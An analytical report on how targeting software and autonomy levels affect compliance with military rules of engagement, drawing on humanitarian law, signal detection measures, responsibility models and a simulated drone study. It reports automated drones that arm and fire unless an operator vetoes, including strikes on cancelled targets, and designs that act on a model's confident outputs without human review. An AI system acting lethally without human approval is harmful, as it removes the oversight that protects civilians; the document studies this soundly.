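# Compliance with Rules of Engagement When Machines Advise on the Use of Force

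## Rules of engagement and the automation of targeting

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority that state when, where, how and against whom armed forces may use force. They bind a pilot over a foreign city, a ship's crew watching an aircraft that does not answer its radio, and a soldier at a roadblock. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, also binds these people, and ROE may be stricter than IHL but never looser. Armed forces now use software in these decisions. Some programs detect and label objects, others rank targets or recommend strikes, and some weapons fire unless a person stops them. How this software affects compliance with ROE, especially when time is short, depends on what the rules require and when in the decision the software is used.

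### Who writes the rules, and what goes into them

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set of ROE, and commanders further down add rules for a region or a mission. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for its lawyers, gives the example of a task force commander who receives rules that don't restrict artillery fire when no observer can see where it lands, and adds such a restriction. He may do so, but the Secretary must be told if it tightens rules that the Secretary approved. He may not loosen his superiors' rules, and must ask for a change if he finds them too tight.

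Elsewhere the authority may be a national government or a body such as the UN or NATO. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew et al., 2009) offers model rules for any country to use, and notes that ROE are commands in some armed forces and guidance in others. Under the Sanremo model, a commander who finds no rule on an action must assume that he has no authority for it beyond self-defence, whereas American commanders may generally use any weapon or tactic they have until someone above them restricts it. An action that the orders don't mention can therefore be forbidden in one force and allowed in another, which makes it harder to count breaches across countries.

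Rules of engagement are only partly based on law. A government may put a lawful target off limits because it fears escalation or foreign opinion, and a commander may withhold a weapon because the mission does not call for it. The finished rules rarely show where each restriction came from, and a soldier has to obey them all.

Rules of engagement may permit force because of a person's conduct or because of his status. In self-defence, a soldier may respond to a hostile act, meaning an attack, or to hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent use of force. In American doctrine "imminent" need not mean immediate, so a person can show hostile intent some time before he fires. To identify hostile intent, Cole and colleagues look for both capability and intention. They list possible signs, such as aiming a weapon or closing to within firing range, but warn that no checklist is conclusive.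 Where time allows, forces should question, warn or change course and watch how the other side reacts. If a competent authority has declared a force hostile, a soldier may attack its members because of their status, so he has to establish membership rather than interpret behaviour.

Troops carry a summary of the rules. Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reproduces the laminated card that all US Army and Marine personnel in Iraq received in 2003. Once the order came, they could attack enemy forces, but only after positive identification, which the card defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who lacked that certainty had to refer the decision to the next commander up. The card barred attacks on anyone who had surrendered, which IHL also forbids. It also barred attacks on roads, bridges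 and dams unless self-defence or a commander's order required them. That restriction is stricter than IHL, under which a bridge that carries enemy armour can be a lawful target. Positive identification is a threshold of belief, and the card gave neither a percentage nor a list of the evidence that would meet it. A soldier also could not be expected to consult the card under fire. *Rules of Engagement*, by the US Army's lawyers, acknowledges that in a crisis he depends on whatever training has fixed in his mind.

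A collateral-damage limit sets the number of civilian casualties that an operation may risk without higher approval. In the air campaign against Islamic State, the US military called this limit the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reported that exceeding it required approval from senior leaders or, in sensitive cases, from the president. When the value was zero, forces could hit a target only if there was no chance of killing civilians, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). The limits changed during the campaign, although the law of proportionality did not. Military Times reported a greater tolerance for civilian casualties, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that the power to accept such a risk had passed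 from the head of US Central Command to the task force commander or his deputy. The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, as the trade publication Defense Daily later noted.

### The law behind the rules

Three duties under IHL apply to every targeting decision. Distinction requires attackers to direct their operations only against combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction or neutralisation, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality sets no numerical limit, but it forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians. Under Article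 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and give a warning where circumstances permit.

An attack can breach ROE and still satisfy all three duties. According to BuzzFeed News, a report on a coalition air strike at Hatra, in Iraq, found that the strike had broken a cut-off value of zero. That finding does not settle whether the strike was lawful, because an attack that kills civilians breaks the proportionality rule only if the expected harm was excessive. In a clearer but hypothetical example based on the Iraq card, a tank platoon that is under no threat destroys a bridge without orders, just before enemy armour crosses it. The platoon has disobeyed the card but has not broken IHL, provided that it took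 precautions and that any civilian harm it expected was proportionate.

Operators can also follow procedure and still violate the law. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that this happened in Gaza. They rely on reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call about Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants. One anonymous source said that staff would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Operators who worked this way followed the procedure their superiors had set, but Amoroso and colleagues judge that the procedure violated the duty to take precautions. Israel answers that its forces verify targets as they would without such software. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support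 Systems*, uses the same reports as an illustration but stresses that their factual basis is in dispute. The reports also describe working practice, not the text of any ROE. Whatever happened in Gaza, permission to attack a class of people does not release anyone from verifying that a particular person belongs to it.

When software nominates a target, checking the name it produces fulfills only part of that duty. Wolf divides the process into stages, and a civilian can wrongly become a target at any of them. Someone decides which class of people or objects counts as a lawful target, such as the active members of an armed group. Someone then chooses whether soldiers who meet people, analysts who read their files, or a program will sort individuals into that class. If a program does the sorting, someone chooses the features it will use. The program then classifies a person, and the force has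 to find that person and confirm their identity. Wolf holds that the duty applies at every stage and that some precautions are beyond the operator's control.

A program might treat frequent changes of telephone as a sign of membership in an armed group. Displaced families also change telephones often, but even a careful operator cannot detect this problem if he sees only the resulting score. Whoever chose the feature could have tested it, and whoever set the threshold for nomination could have set it higher. States commonly read "feasible" verification as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time. A staff that spends months building a target database can verify far more before the first nomination than a crew can with a missile inbound.

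### One strike, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a lorry backing into a barn beside three occupied houses. An analyst may notice the lorry, or a detection program that scans many video feeds at once may flag it for him.

The staff must then decide what the lorry is, and the ROE may prescribe what evidence they need. One model rule in the Sanremo menu requires identification by sight. Another requires sight plus a stated number of other means, such as thermal imaging, intercepted signals, and the origin and behaviour of a track. A third prohibits the use of information from a specified source. The menu dates from 2009 and has no separate entry for software classifiers, but a commander could use similar rules to order that a program's label counts as one means among several, or that it does not count at all.

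If the staff conclude that the lorry carries a rocket launcher, they must then answer the ten questions in the model checklist that Cole and colleagues provide. The first five are whether the ROE authorise the attack, whether the object is on a no-strike or restricted list, whether it contributes effectively to enemy action, whether destroying it would offer a definite advantage, and whether they expect civilian harm. If they do expect harm, they must also ask whether their orders permit any, whether another target would bring the same advantage at less risk, whether they have taken all feasible precautions, whether they have given a warning where they could, and whether the harm would be excessive.

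Software can instantly compare coordinates with a no-strike list and estimate the blast damage to the three houses. Deciding whether the harm would be excessive requires weighing civilian lives against a military advantage, and the answer is not in any database. The checklist also begins with a description of the target, but none of its ten questions covers how sure anyone is that the description is true. If a program has mislabelled a farmer's lorry, the staff can answer every question in good faith and still kill the farmer.

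Next, the commander named in the ROE decides whether to approve the attack. The ROE may reserve this decision for a senior commander, in which case the permission cannot be used until that commander activates it. A crew or a machine then aims and releases the weapon. The duty to reassess continues until impact. If children come out of a house, for example, the case for the attack has changed, and a person or machine has to detect this.

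### What the machine does, and what happens if nobody acts

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, sort such steps into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. In the strike on the barn, the drone's detection program acquires information, and the classifier and the blast estimate analyse it. Recommending a strike tonight with a particular bomb is part of selecting a decision, and an automatic release would carry it out. Designers can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. THAAD, an American ballistic missile defence system, automates the first three functions to a relatively high degree and leaves the fourth under human control.

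The difference between software that analyses information and software that recommends a decision matters a good deal. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software listed possible pairings with facts such as distances, but recommended none. The other versions ranked all the pairings, showed the best three, or named a single best choice. The recommendations were right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in another. Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate, and accuracy improved most when the software named one choice. Wrong recommendations drastically reduced accuracy in all three forms, but errors in the plain list did not. Accuracy fell further with the more reliable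 software, presumably because people had stopped checking it. The result is old and comes from a simulation, but it led Parasuraman and colleagues to advise that, for lethal decisions, automation of the choice itself should stay at a moderate level.

A system's level of autonomy describes how much of the sequence from detection to attack the machine carries out, and what it does if no human acts. With a human in the loop, an attack goes ahead only if a person approves it, while with a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless a person stops it, which human-factors researchers call management by exception. The operator may see the same screen in both arrangements, but they differ in what the system does if the operator has not acted when the time to decide runs out.

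A decision-support system detects, ranks or recommends and leaves the decision to a person, so, as Wolf points out, it has a human in the loop by definition. But that person may give the decision little thought. An operator who approves every recommendation within seconds may add no more protection than one who sits beside an automatic weapon and never presses the stop button.

### Haste, trust and distrust

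Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an officer fires on an aircraft that the display labels hostile, although its transponder signal and steady climb suggest an airliner. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a planner sees no warning about a protected site and does not check the map, which shows a clinic there. Either error can lead to an attack that the ROE forbid, or to a failure to fire when the ROE allow it and the unit needs protection.

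Amoroso and colleagues offer several reasons why military staff might be prone to this bias. The machine's recommendation anchors later judgements. The target is easy to see on the screen, while reasons to doubt it take effort to find. An operator who wrongly overrides the machine must answer for it personally, whereas one who wrongly follows it can blame the machine. These mechanisms are plausible, but they are drawn mostly from general psychology and aviation, and Amoroso and colleagues describe their evidence for military cases as anecdotal.

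People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm. This can look like healthy scepticism, and it may prevent a wrongful attack when the advice is to strike. But software also issues warnings, and an officer who dismisses a correct alert that civilians have entered the building, when he would have heeded it from a colleague, has breached the rules because of aversion. Compliance therefore depends on whether the machine was right and what the rules required, not on whether the officer trusted it.

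Lack of time could plausibly strengthen either tendency. Inherent time pressure comes from the threat itself. A ballistic missile, for example, typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and commanders cannot extend that time. Imposed time pressure comes from quotas, workload or a chosen pace. In the reports on which Amoroso and colleagues rely, an Israeli source likened target production to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they generated. Inherent time pressure limits what anyone can feasibly verify. Commanders can relax time pressure they have imposed, so they have a much weaker claim that further checking was not feasible.

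This leads to two opposed expectations about how machines will affect compliance with ROE. The hopeful one is that machines will prevent violations that people commit in haste, when they misread a radar track, forget a restriction or panic. A machine that sorts the data in seconds and never tires would remove the cause of such mistakes and give people more time to think. The other expectation is that people who are given a ready-made answer will take less care and feel less responsible, and so will check less at the moments when checking matters most.

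Amoroso and colleagues test the hope that automation will give decision-makers more time against the case of nuclear early warning, where its appeal is strongest, and find it doubtful. A program's overall accuracy does not show whether a particular alarm is false. Such programs can also make errors that no human observer would make, and they are often opaque. Decision-makers therefore need time to check the alarm, which may use up all the time the program saved. This objection assumes that people do check. In a conventional campaign, nobody has to use the saved time for checking, and a commander may prefer to use it on more targets.

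## Measuring compliance when a machine advises

Whether machine advice appears to help people follow the rules depends partly on what researchers measure. Studies of decision aids usually record how often people agree with the aid or how often their final answer is correct, but neither figure measures breaches. Suppose the ROE require a second sensor to confirm a program's label before a strike. If the program correctly labels a lorry as a rocket launcher and an operator approves the strike on the label alone, he has agreed with the machine and hit a real launcher, but he has broken the rules. In another case, an operator waits for a thermal image that seems to confirm the label, obtains every approval he needs and attacks, but the lorry was carrying irrigation pipe. He was wrong about the target, yet he may have complied, because a rule that requires reasonable certainty allows for honest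 mistakes.

The term "compliance" can also mislead. Douer and Meyer (2019) explain in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that human-factors researchers use "compliance" for responding when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for staying passive while the system is silent. An operator with perfect compliance in that sense responds to every alarm, true or false. If the alarms are target nominations and some are wrong, he will repeatedly breach the ROE.

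*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI advice that measure only accuracy and agreement, because these measures don't show whether a design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide. Such a change matters a great deal for ROE, since a requirement for positive identification is a requirement for evidence. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure the change.

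### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how well a person or an instrument tells two kinds of event apart when the evidence is uncertain. For ROE, the two kinds are permitted targets and forbidden targets. The hit rate H is the share of permitted targets that a reviewer approves for attack, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of forbidden targets that the reviewer approves. Each false alarm is a wrongful engagement. A miss is a permitted target that the reviewer does not approve, and it is a wrongful restraint if the task called for an attack.

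The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. Lawful targets give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, and he approves whatever exceeds his threshold. If both sets follow normal curves of equal spread, H and F are enough to work out how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Then:

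d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves. When it is zero, the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of his threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. He approves on weak evidence when c is negative and wants strong evidence when it is positive.

Rules of engagement can change either c or d'. An order to hold fire in doubtful cases raises c. A rule that requires sight plus a second means of identification should also raise d', because it brings in new evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring AI systems as signal detection, notes that the relevant cues have to be accessible and timely, and that the overseer has to be able to notice them. An operator who sees only a score lacks those cues, so his d' will be low.

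### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A program examines 1,000 tracks. The ROE permit attacks on 100 of them and forbid attacks on the other 900. Any attack on one of the 900 counts as wrongful, even if it is an honest mistake. The program flags 90 of the 100 lawful targets and 45 of the other 900 tracks. A reviewer sees only these 135 flagged tracks, so he cannot recover the ten lawful targets that the program missed.

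A careful reviewer approves 95 per cent of the lawful flags and 20 per cent of the unlawful ones, which results on average in 85.5 lawful attacks and 9 wrongful ones. A hurried reviewer approves 98 per cent of the lawful flags and 60 per cent of the unlawful ones, which results on average in 88.2 lawful attacks and 27 wrongful ones.

For the careful reviewer, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.2) is −0.84, so d' is about 2.5 and c about −0.4. For the hurried reviewer, z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.6) is 0.25, so d' is about 1.8 and c about −1.15. Haste makes him worse at telling the flags apart and lowers the amount of evidence he requires. It adds fewer than three lawful attacks and 18 wrongful ones.

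The usual measures barely show this. The hurried reviewer agrees with 85 per cent of the flags and the careful one with 70 per cent, which could be mistaken for healthy trust in a good program. Accuracy over all 1,000 tracks falls only from 97.7 to 96.1 per cent, because most tracks were never candidates for attack, and even a unit that never fired would score 90 per cent.

Some evidence from outside the military suggests that haste increases agreement with a machine's advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, reported that an index of reliance on the advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The increase was statistically significant but modest, and it does not show how many more wrong recommendations people accepted.

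A negative criterion is not a fault in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in the same way and finds that a tendency to accept advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. But accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which few commanders would do. Douer and Meyer use a standard formula for the best threshold, β*, which is the ratio of unlawful to lawful cases multiplied by how bad a wrongful attack is relative to a missed target. A reviewer's actual threshold, β, is given by ln β = d' × c. Among the 135 flags, the ratio of unlawful to lawful is one half. Together, these formulas imply that the careful reviewer behaves as if a wrongful attack were about three quarters as bad as a missed target, and the hurried reviewer as if it were a quarter as bad. A reviewer with the same sensitivity as the careful one, who thought a wrongful attack ten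 times as bad as a missed target, would approve about 72 per cent of the lawful flags and 3 per cent of the unlawful ones. That would mean about 65 lawful attacks and between one and two wrongful ones.

The formula also shows why base rates matter. The program wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the unlawful tracks, yet a third of its flags are wrong, because unlawful tracks outnumber lawful ones nine to one. If only 10 of the 1,000 tracks were lawful targets, the same program would flag 9 of them and 49.5 others. The careful reviewer, with the same H and F and therefore the same d' and c, would then make 8.6 lawful attacks and 9.9 wrongful ones, so most of his attacks would be breaches. Tests on a range with many lawful targets can therefore make a system look more compliant than it would be in airspace where most tracks are airliners.

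Calculating both rates also requires knowing whether each flag was correct, including those the reviewer rejected. Experimenters know this by design. After a real campaign, investigators may learn that a strike hit civilians, but they seldom learn whether the rejected flags were correct, so they can rarely calculate d'.

### When time runs out

Suppose the careful reviewer cannot get through the queue, and 30 per cent of both the lawful and the unlawful flags time out before he reaches them. He decides the remaining 70 per cent as before, which gives 59.9 lawful attacks and 6.3 wrongful ones. With a human in the loop, the system holds fire when time runs out, so those are the totals. With a human on the loop, it attacks instead, which adds 27 lawful attacks and 13.5 wrongful ones.

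| Arrangement | Flags that end in an attack | Lawful attacks | Wrongful attacks | Accuracy over all tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, no time-outs | 70% | 85.5 | 9 | 97.7% |
| Hurried reviewer, no time-outs | 85% | 88.2 | 27 | 96.1% |
| Careful reviewer, 30% time out, hold fire | 49% | 59.9 | 6.3 | 95.4% |
| Careful reviewer, 30% time out, attack | 79% | 86.9 | 19.8 | 96.7% |

The default can matter as much as the reviewer's judgement. Haste tripled the number of wrongful attacks, and switching the default from holding fire to attacking slightly more than triples it, even though the reviewer judges equally well under either default. If half the flags timed out, a careful reviewer on a system that attacks by default would be party to 27 wrongful attacks, the same number as the hurried reviewer. Accuracy is again a poor guide to compliance, since it is higher when the default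 is to attack.

Holding fire gives up two lawful attacks for every wrongful one it prevents, so it is the better default only if a wrongful attack is more than twice as bad as a missed target. A staff choosing buildings to bomb would surely think so, but a ship's crew might not if the missed target is a missile heading toward them. It is also hard to describe a flag that is right two times in three as providing the reasonable certainty needed for positive identification.

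The assumption that time-outs occur at random makes the attacking default look better than it should. Reviewers are likely to spend longest on doubtful cases, and if unlawful targets are more common among these, the default will attack a higher proportion of unlawful targets than the table shows. Some designs bypass review even when there is time for it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) analyses a system that acts directly on the model's confident outputs and passes only the uncertain ones to a person. A weapon built that way would act on the model's confident mistakes without review.

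### How much of the outcome is the human's

A reviewer who approves almost everything is formally in charge of each attack but changes few of them. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of such a person's causal responsibility, meaning their actual influence on the outcome. The measure does not settle who is legally or morally to blame.

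The measure uses entropy, a gauge of how unpredictable something is. A yes-or-no choice has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely and zero if the answer is certain. Let Y be the machine's classification and X the human's choice to attack or not. The human's share is then:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here H stands for entropy, not the hit rate as it did earlier. The denominator is the total unpredictability of the person's choices, and the numerator is the unpredictability that remains once the machine's output is known. The ratio is 0 if the output fully determines what the person does and 1 if the person's choices are independent of it.

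In the invented example without time-outs, the careful reviewer attacks 9.45 per cent of all tracks, which gives an entropy of 0.451 bits. Tracks without a flag leave no uncertainty, because he never attacks them. Flagged tracks make up 13.5 per cent of the total, and he approves attacks on 70 per cent of them, which leaves 0.881 bits for each flagged track, or 0.119 bits averaged over all tracks. His share is 0.119 divided by 0.451, or about 26 per cent. The hurried reviewer's share is about 16 per cent, and a reviewer who approves every flag has a share of zero.

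The human share shrinks as the machine improves because a sensible operator relies on it more. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator sets a low threshold for calling something a target when the machine classifies it as a target, and a high one when the machine classifies it as noise. The more sensitive the machine, the further apart these thresholds should be, until the operator's own impression almost never changes the decision. They apply the model to a schematic autonomous weapon, where a fifth of the objects it encounters are targets. When the machine's sensitivity (d') is more than twice the human's, the human share drops below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the human share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good at the task and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor at it, because a poor machine adds little to the operator's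 own judgment.

The human share also depends on how designers and operators weigh errors. If they weigh them very differently, the machine will recommend attacks that the operator has reason to reject. Douer and Meyer calculate that, with a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the human share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the two response criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator under restrictive ROE who works with a program tuned to avoid missing targets would be in this position.

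In this model, it makes no difference whether the human is in the loop or on the loop. Douer and Meyer conclude that the distinction is not always as substantial as people think, but they get this result because their model leaves out time. In the worked example, the time-out default alone raises wrongful attacks from 6.3 to 19.8.

### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and judged from its length whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an aid's verdict. The experimenters varied how far the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so that half the students had a d' of 1 and the other half a d' of 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak aid (d' of 1) and a strong one (d' of 2.3).

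In three of the four pairings, the share that the students took was within 13 percentage points of the prediction. The exception was weak students with the strong aid, who took a share of 46 per cent when the model predicted 12. These students overestimated their own ability to judge the rectangle. Their combined d' was 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the light.

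The formula counts any departure from the machine's advice, wise or foolish, so a larger human share does not necessarily mean better control. In the invented example, a reviewer who tossed a coin over every flag would have a share of about 38 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the careful reviewer.

In a second experiment, 30 students with a d' of 1 used two strong aids, one of which was set to miss almost no defects. That aid's light was red on 80 per cent of trials, but only 51 per cent of its red lights were correct. The students took 85 per cent of the responsibility with this aid and 43 per cent with the other. They were right to discount its red light, but they also made too little use of its green light, which was correct 99 per cent of the time. If operators treat a targeting program the same way, frequent false alarms could lead them to disregard it even when it correctly indicates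 that something is not a target.

The students also rated how much they had contributed, and these ratings followed the measured shares closely. Weak students gave themselves 4.3 out of 7 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one. Their opinion of the aid's ability accounted for more of these ratings than their actual contribution did. They judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves.

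Managers may assign an operator more responsibility than his computed share. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a dairy where an alert signals that a milk tank is empty and needs flushing. The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time, so an operator does best to obey it even when he doubts it, and his computed share of responsibility is zero. When they described an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined a full tank, the shift supervisor held him fully responsible and the managers largely agreed. The control-room operator who read the same story rated his responsibility low. Only five people answered, so this is an illustration rather than a finding about managers in general.

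The zero also depends on the cost of a wrong flush, which was about seven times that of an unnecessary trip to look in the tank. On the dairy's figures, an operator who doubted an alert should have gone to look if a wrong flush had cost more than about 440 times as much as the trip. Where a mistake would kill a family and a check would take fifteen minutes, a human check may be worth making even if the machine is highly reliable.

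The model treats human and machine abilities as fixed, so it does not fit an operator who is learning or tiring. The weapon calculations also assume a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has information independent of the machine's. An operator who watches the same video feed that the classifier analyzes lacks that independent information. The experiments involved mostly engineering students, who received immediate feedback. A targeting officer may wait weeks for feedback or never get it.

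The share is an average over many decisions, so it also cannot be used to judge a single strike. For single decisions, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, measure how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and how reasonable the decision was given everything he knew. In their example, a system's alert alone implies a 72 per cent chance that a signal is real, while what the operator has seen for himself implies 1 per cent. Combined correctly, the two give 8 per cent. He rejects the alert, and the signal turns out to be real. They attribute 79 per cent of the information to him and rate his decision as entirely reasonable, despite the loss. An inquiry into a strike could use the same approach, but it would first have to reconstruct what the operator saw and put a value on each possible mistake.

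## Simulated strike missions at different levels of automation

In a simulated mission, researchers decide in advance which targets are forbidden, so they can count every attack on one. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, counted such attacks in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They varied how much the software did and how often the orders changed, so their results are relevant to both automation and haste. But the experiment was small and is more than 20 years old.

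### One operator and four armed drones

Twelve people took part. Nine were officer cadets or serving US Air Force officers, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each ran two half-hour missions alone. Four drones had to destroy 19 targets at times set by an air tasking order, the document that assigns targets to aircraft. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator steered them around threats, changed the plan when new orders arrived, and answered a superior's questions in a chat window. Events happened about four times faster than in a real strike.

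Each target had a 10-second window for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second window for firing it. Under the simulation's rules of engagement, a drone could fire only if it was at the target, had already armed, and would finish firing before the window closed. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version. In the first three versions, the operator had to order every arming and firing. The fourth, which Mitchell and colleagues call "super active", used management by exception, meaning that the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action during a countdown of up to 30 seconds.

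| Version | What the software did | If the operator did nothing at a target | Score in the fast mission | Wrongful strikes in the fast mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed times and next actions in a table | Drone circled | Middling | Most |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | Drone circled | Middling | Joint fewest |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested delays | Drone circled | Lowest | Joint fewest |
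| Super active | Drew the timeline, armed and fired | Drone armed and fired | Highest | More than passive or active |

Every participant flew one slow mission, with seven changes of plan, and one fast mission, with 13. In the fast mission, two or three changes sometimes arrived within a minute. A new target or threat might appear, a drone might develop a fault and have to return, or headquarters might cancel a strike.

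### What management by exception gained

Mitchell and colleagues scored each mission from 0 to 1,000. Scores ranged from 122 to 1,000 and averaged 734. The faster tempo clearly lowered scores, but the effect of the software version was only borderline (p = 0.076; the usual threshold is 0.05). Management by exception had the best scores, but in the fast mission its lead was statistically significant only over the active version, and in the slow mission no two versions differed significantly.

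It had a more consistent advantage in waiting time, the time drones spent idle or doing the wrong thing until the operator dealt with them. Operators who didn't have to press the firing button also better understood what was happening on the map, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. They answered the chat questions as slowly as the manual group did, which suggests that they had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think that keeping up with a process they weren't carrying out themselves took extra mental effort.

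The active version did worst, which surprised its designers. It highlighted periods up to 15 minutes ahead when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested asking headquarters to postpone a strike. The chance of approval depended on how early the operator asked:

P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

Here t is the number of seconds before the deadline. A request made one minute ahead had about a 12 per cent chance of success, one made five minutes ahead 49 per cent, and one made 15 minutes ahead 86 per cent. Participants knew only that it was better to ask early. Under pressure, many kept asking until the last moment and neglected the other drones while they tried to perfect the whole schedule, so advice meant to reduce their workload gave them another task.

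This result seems to contradict Ruff and others, who found in 2002 that people supervising several simulated drones did best when the software asked for consent before acting. But the MIT experiment didn't test that kind of software. Its active version gave advice about the timetable and never proposed a strike for the operator to approve.

### Strikes on cancelled targets

Mitchell and colleagues' experiment tested whether people would obey a late order not to fire. The forbidden targets had been on the tasking order until headquarters removed them, and a red message in the chat window, with a sound alert, notified the operator of the change. The study's summary states that management by exception led to more cases in which a drone destroyed "a friendly target", but the experiment did not test positive identification, because nobody had to tell friend from enemy or a combatant from a civilian.

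The rules built into the software could not prevent these strikes on cancelled targets. The arming and firing buttons worked only when the drone was in the right place at the right time, so nobody could break those rules, and the automatic version followed them too. But a cancelled target could still meet these conditions, because the operator had to act on the cancellation message. A commander who hears that a weapon has its rules of engagement programmed in would need to ask which rules those are and how a change made during the mission reaches the weapon.

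The participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, one in the slow missions and seven in the fast ones. Each person had two chances to make this mistake at the slow tempo and three at the fast one, so the error rates were about 4 per cent and 19 per cent. The difference in the number of strikes was statistically significant. The difference between software versions was not (p = 0.878), but with only seven strikes spread across four groups of three people, the experiment was unlikely to detect such a difference. It therefore neither establishes nor rules out that management by exception causes wrongful strikes.

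Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators in the automatic version became complacent and may have shown automation bias, since they readily changed routes but were reluctant to interfere with firing. That may be so, but the manual group destroyed the most cancelled targets even though it had no automatic firing to defer to. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this group made mistakes because the operators had fallen into a fixed routine of scanning the screens and because cancellations usually arrived shortly before the strike was due. Short notice could explain the mistakes in both groups.

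The faster tempo also made participants miss many more of the targets they were supposed to destroy. Adding up the misses that Mitchell and colleagues list for each target gives 14 out of 228 at the slow tempo and 60 out of 228 at the fast one, or hit rates of 94 and 74 per cent. If strikes on cancelled targets count as false alarms, sensitivity (d') falls from about 3.3 to about 1.5, while the criterion (c) stays near 0.1. On these figures, the faster tempo made operators worse at carrying out their orders but no more inclined to fire. The hurried reviewer in the earlier invented example, by contrast, also lowered his threshold.

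This rough calculation pools the four versions and treats a drone that arrived late the same as one that held its fire. It also assumes every drone reached the cancelled targets. If some didn't, there were fewer real chances to make the mistake, so the true false-alarm rates were higher and the operators may have been more ready to fire after all.

### How the score valued a wrongful strike

The main finding, that management by exception performed best, depends on how Mitchell and colleagues awarded points. Participants lost 45 points, the value of an average target, for destroying a cancelled target. They lost 60 if a drone returned to base a minute late and 50 for five hits from enemy fire. Each mission offered roughly 1,000 points, so a participant could destroy a cancelled target, do everything else perfectly, and still score about 950.

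This scoring treats a wrongful engagement as about as bad as a missed target, although Mitchell and colleagues write that bombing a wrong target is probably much worse than missing one. If the penalty had been ten times as large, a single wrongful strike would have taken away about two fifths of a perfect score, and a different version might have scored highest. They conclude that the passive version probably offered the best balance. It produced reasonable scores at either tempo with a low workload, and it tied for the fewest wrongful strikes.

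### Overload and the default

Operators who had too much to do either gave up on one or more drones and managed the rest fairly well, or tried to control all four and missed most of their deadlines. One participant left a drone circling over a target for more than seven minutes.

In the first three versions, a neglected drone could do little harm to anyone on the ground because it circled until somebody gave it an order. In the automatic version, it would have destroyed a cancelled target if it reached it on time. What the drone does without orders therefore matters most when the operator is overloaded, which is also when he is least likely to notice a countdown. Operators using the automatic version correctly stopped 13 strikes, but used the veto button for only five of them. For the rest, they generally removed the target from the drone's route, although this took more steps. Mitchell and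 colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the problem and weren't just clicking on warnings. Operators would also have needed time to change the plan in this way.

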